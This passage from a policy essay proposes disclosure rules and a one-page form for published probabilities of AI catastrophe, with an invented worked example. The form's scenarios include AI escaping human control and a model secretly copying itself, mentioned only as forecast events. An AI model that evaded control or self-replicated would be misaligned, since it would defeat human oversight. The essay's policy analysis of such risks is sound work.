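The Information Quality Act of 2000 covers information that American agencies give the public. Guidelines from the White House budget office require an agency that publishes influential scientific or statistical information to disclose enough about its data and methods for a qualified outsider to reproduce the analysis. People affected by the information can ask for corrections. The guidelines exempt anything the agency clearly presents as somebody's opinion. An agency could therefore quote Amodei's 25% without explaining it, but would have to disclose its data and methods if it adopted 25% as its own estimate.

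Britain's rules for official analysis are the most useful precedent for AI forecasts because their requirements vary with how the government will use the analysis. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) requires someone independent of the analyst to check every piece of official analysis. Checking should increase with the complexity and novelty of the work, the damage an error could do, and how heavily a decision depends on the analysis. Analysts should log each assumption, recording who made it, why, how reliable it is and how much it affects the result.

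Departments should also publish a list of their most important models at least once a year, though they can leave some out for reasons such as national security or commercial interests. In this guidance, "should" means officials must comply or explain why they have not. If a British department used a probability of AI catastrophe to justify a costly law, these rules would already call for most of what Narayanan and Kapoor want.

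### Three designs

A universal duty would require everyone who publishes a probability of AI catastrophe to explain it. It would apply equally to company leaders, campaigners and academics, and make their estimates easier to compare. In the United States it would probably be unconstitutional, and in any country it could silence insiders or push people into using vague language. It would also waste effort. If each of the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 survey had spent two hours on an explanation, they would have spent about 5,600 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work, explaining answers that would only be used in aggregate.

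Under the second design, the duty would increase with the use that somebody makes of the number. It could work like this:

| Use | Who has to act | What they provide |
|---|---|---|
| Social media post or interview | Nobody | Nothing |
| News report | The editor | The speaker's exact words, the event and the date, or a note that the speaker gave none |
| Research paper or survey | The author or organiser | A definition, the method, the range and any interests |
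| Company submission to a regulator | The company | A completed form, with relevant test results |
| Main evidence for a costly or coercive measure | The officials who rely on it | A completed form, an independent check and a sensitivity analysis |

Most of these requirements would not compel private speech. Hubinger could post "more than 10%" without explanation, and officials who wanted to base a law on it would have to ask him for his reasons. If he declined, they could commission their own estimate.

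That would take time, which might be a serious problem if the warning were urgent. A government could allow officials to act on an unexplained number in an emergency, provided they published their reasons and set a date to review the decision. Rules for officials also do not bind elected politicians, who could go on quoting any figure they liked. Officials might rely on a number privately and leave it out of their published case. To discourage this, the rule should cover any claim about the size of the risk, including verbal ones such as "negligible".

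The third design is a voluntary standard, which research groups and publishers could adopt within months and use in any country. People with something to hide could ignore it, but if most serious forecasters followed it, readers would notice when somebody didn't. A voluntary standard can also become more powerful when companies can use it to show that they are meeting a legal duty, as they can with the EU code.

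The second design is the best of the three for decisions that impose large costs because it puts the burden on the people who want to use the number. News reports and research would still need a voluntary standard, because the state has little power to make rules for them.

### A one-page disclosure form

The form below is for an estimate by Rosa, a safety researcher at Northgate AI. Rosa, the company and the numbers are all invented.

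| Field | Rosa's entry |
|---|---|
| Event | AI that has escaped human control kills more than 10% of humanity within five years |
| Date | The deaths begin by 31 December 2045 |
| Conditions | Governments do not ban superintelligence |
| Method | A model with three steps: (1) somebody builds AI that outperforms people at nearly all work; (2) people permanently lose control of it; (3) it causes the event. Each step assumes the ones before it |
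| Inputs and weights | Rapid progress, weight 40%: 90%, 20%, 30%. Slow progress, weight 60%: 30%, 10%, 30%. Step 1 draws on measured trends; steps 2 and 3 and the weights are judgement only |
| Allowance for error | 20% chance that the model is wrong, with a 5% risk in that case (judgement only) |
| Result | 3.2% |
| Range | 1–12%, using 5–50% (rapid) and 2.5–25% (slow) for step 2, and 10–60% for step 3 |
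| What would change it | Independent testers find by the end of 2029 that a widely used AI model has secretly copied itself (20% likely): 5.3%. They find nothing of the kind: 2.6% |
| Details withheld | One unpublished test result, for security reasons. Without it, step 2 under rapid progress would be 10% and the result 2.3% |
| Interests | Salary from Northgate AI, and shares worth about two years' pay. The company read this form before publication |

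Anyone can check the result. The three steps give

0.4 × (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3) + 0.6 × (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.3) = 2.7%

and the allowance for error raises this to

0.8 × 2.7% + 0.2 × 5% = 3.2%

Almost a third of the total comes from the allowance, which is pure judgement. A critic who thinks a 5% risk is too high for that case can change it to 1%, which lowers the result to 2.4%. The entry on what would change the estimate is also consistent, because 20% of 5.3% plus 80% of 2.6% again gives about 3.2%.

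### When there is no model

Some people have a probability but no model. The form should let them write "judgement only" under method and leave the inputs blank. They would still define the event, declare their interests, and give a date, a range and something that would change their mind. If the form required a model, they could easily invent one. Someone who had already decided on 10% could write down three steps with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 40%, which multiply to 10%, and readers would think the number was better supported than it was.

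Officials can still test a judgement that its author can't explain. The Government Analysis Function recommends automatic tests of whether "black box" models, whose inner workings people can't easily see, behave as expected. An official could similarly ask the forecaster about several related events and check that the answers are consistent, or look at their record on shorter-range questions. "Judgement only" should not disqualify an estimate, but a government would need other evidence before using it to justify a ban.

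### Gaming and dangerous details

Forecasters could also game the form by choosing which event to estimate. A company that wanted a low number could estimate the chance of human extinction, while a campaigner who wanted a high one could count any incident that killed 50 people. The form could prevent this by asking everyone for the probabilities of the same two events, such as the death of 10% of humanity and extinction, along with any other event they wanted to add. A range of 0.1–90% would be harder to deal with, because it might reflect the forecaster's real uncertainty. Officials could accept it on that basis, but it would be little help in deciding whether a costly law was worthwhile.

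It is hard to tell from a single form whether someone invented the inputs to fit a number, so old versions should stay public, with a note explaining each change. If Rosa's testers found a self-copying model in 2029 and she left her estimate at 3.2%, readers could ask why she had not raised it to 5.3% as she had said she would.

Some explanations would be dangerous to publish in full, for example if they described how an AI model had helped to design a virus. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let companies remove details to protect public safety, security or trade secrets. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Rosa's form also shows how the missing result affected her estimate. Readers can't verify that effect, but a regulator with access to the full version could.

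### Conflicts of interest

Rosa's shares might lose value if her estimate led to strict regulation, which gives her a reason to keep it low. But they might gain value if a high estimate made Northgate's technology look powerful or led to rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford. Readers therefore can't correct for her interest by adding or subtracting a few points. They can look more closely at the inputs she had a reason to skew, and compare them with the inputs of people with different interests.

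People outside AI companies may also have something to gain. A campaign group may raise more money when people are frightened, an author may sell more books, and an investor may profit if the public thinks AI is safe. Researchers may also depend on funders with strong views about AI, as critics of the 2023 survey pointed out. Whether an estimate is high or low, the form should cover pay, shares, research funding and campaign roles. People could report shareholdings in broad bands to protect their privacy. The form should also record whether an employer or funder saw the estimate before publication and asked for changes.

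A financial interest should not disqualify a forecaster. The people who know most about unreleased AI models usually work for the companies that build them, so a panel that excluded them would lose much of the best information. A government could instead include them, publish their interests and report the panel's result both with and without them. If the median were 3% with company employees and 8% without them, officials would know that the choice of panellists mattered and could look for the inputs that explained the gap.
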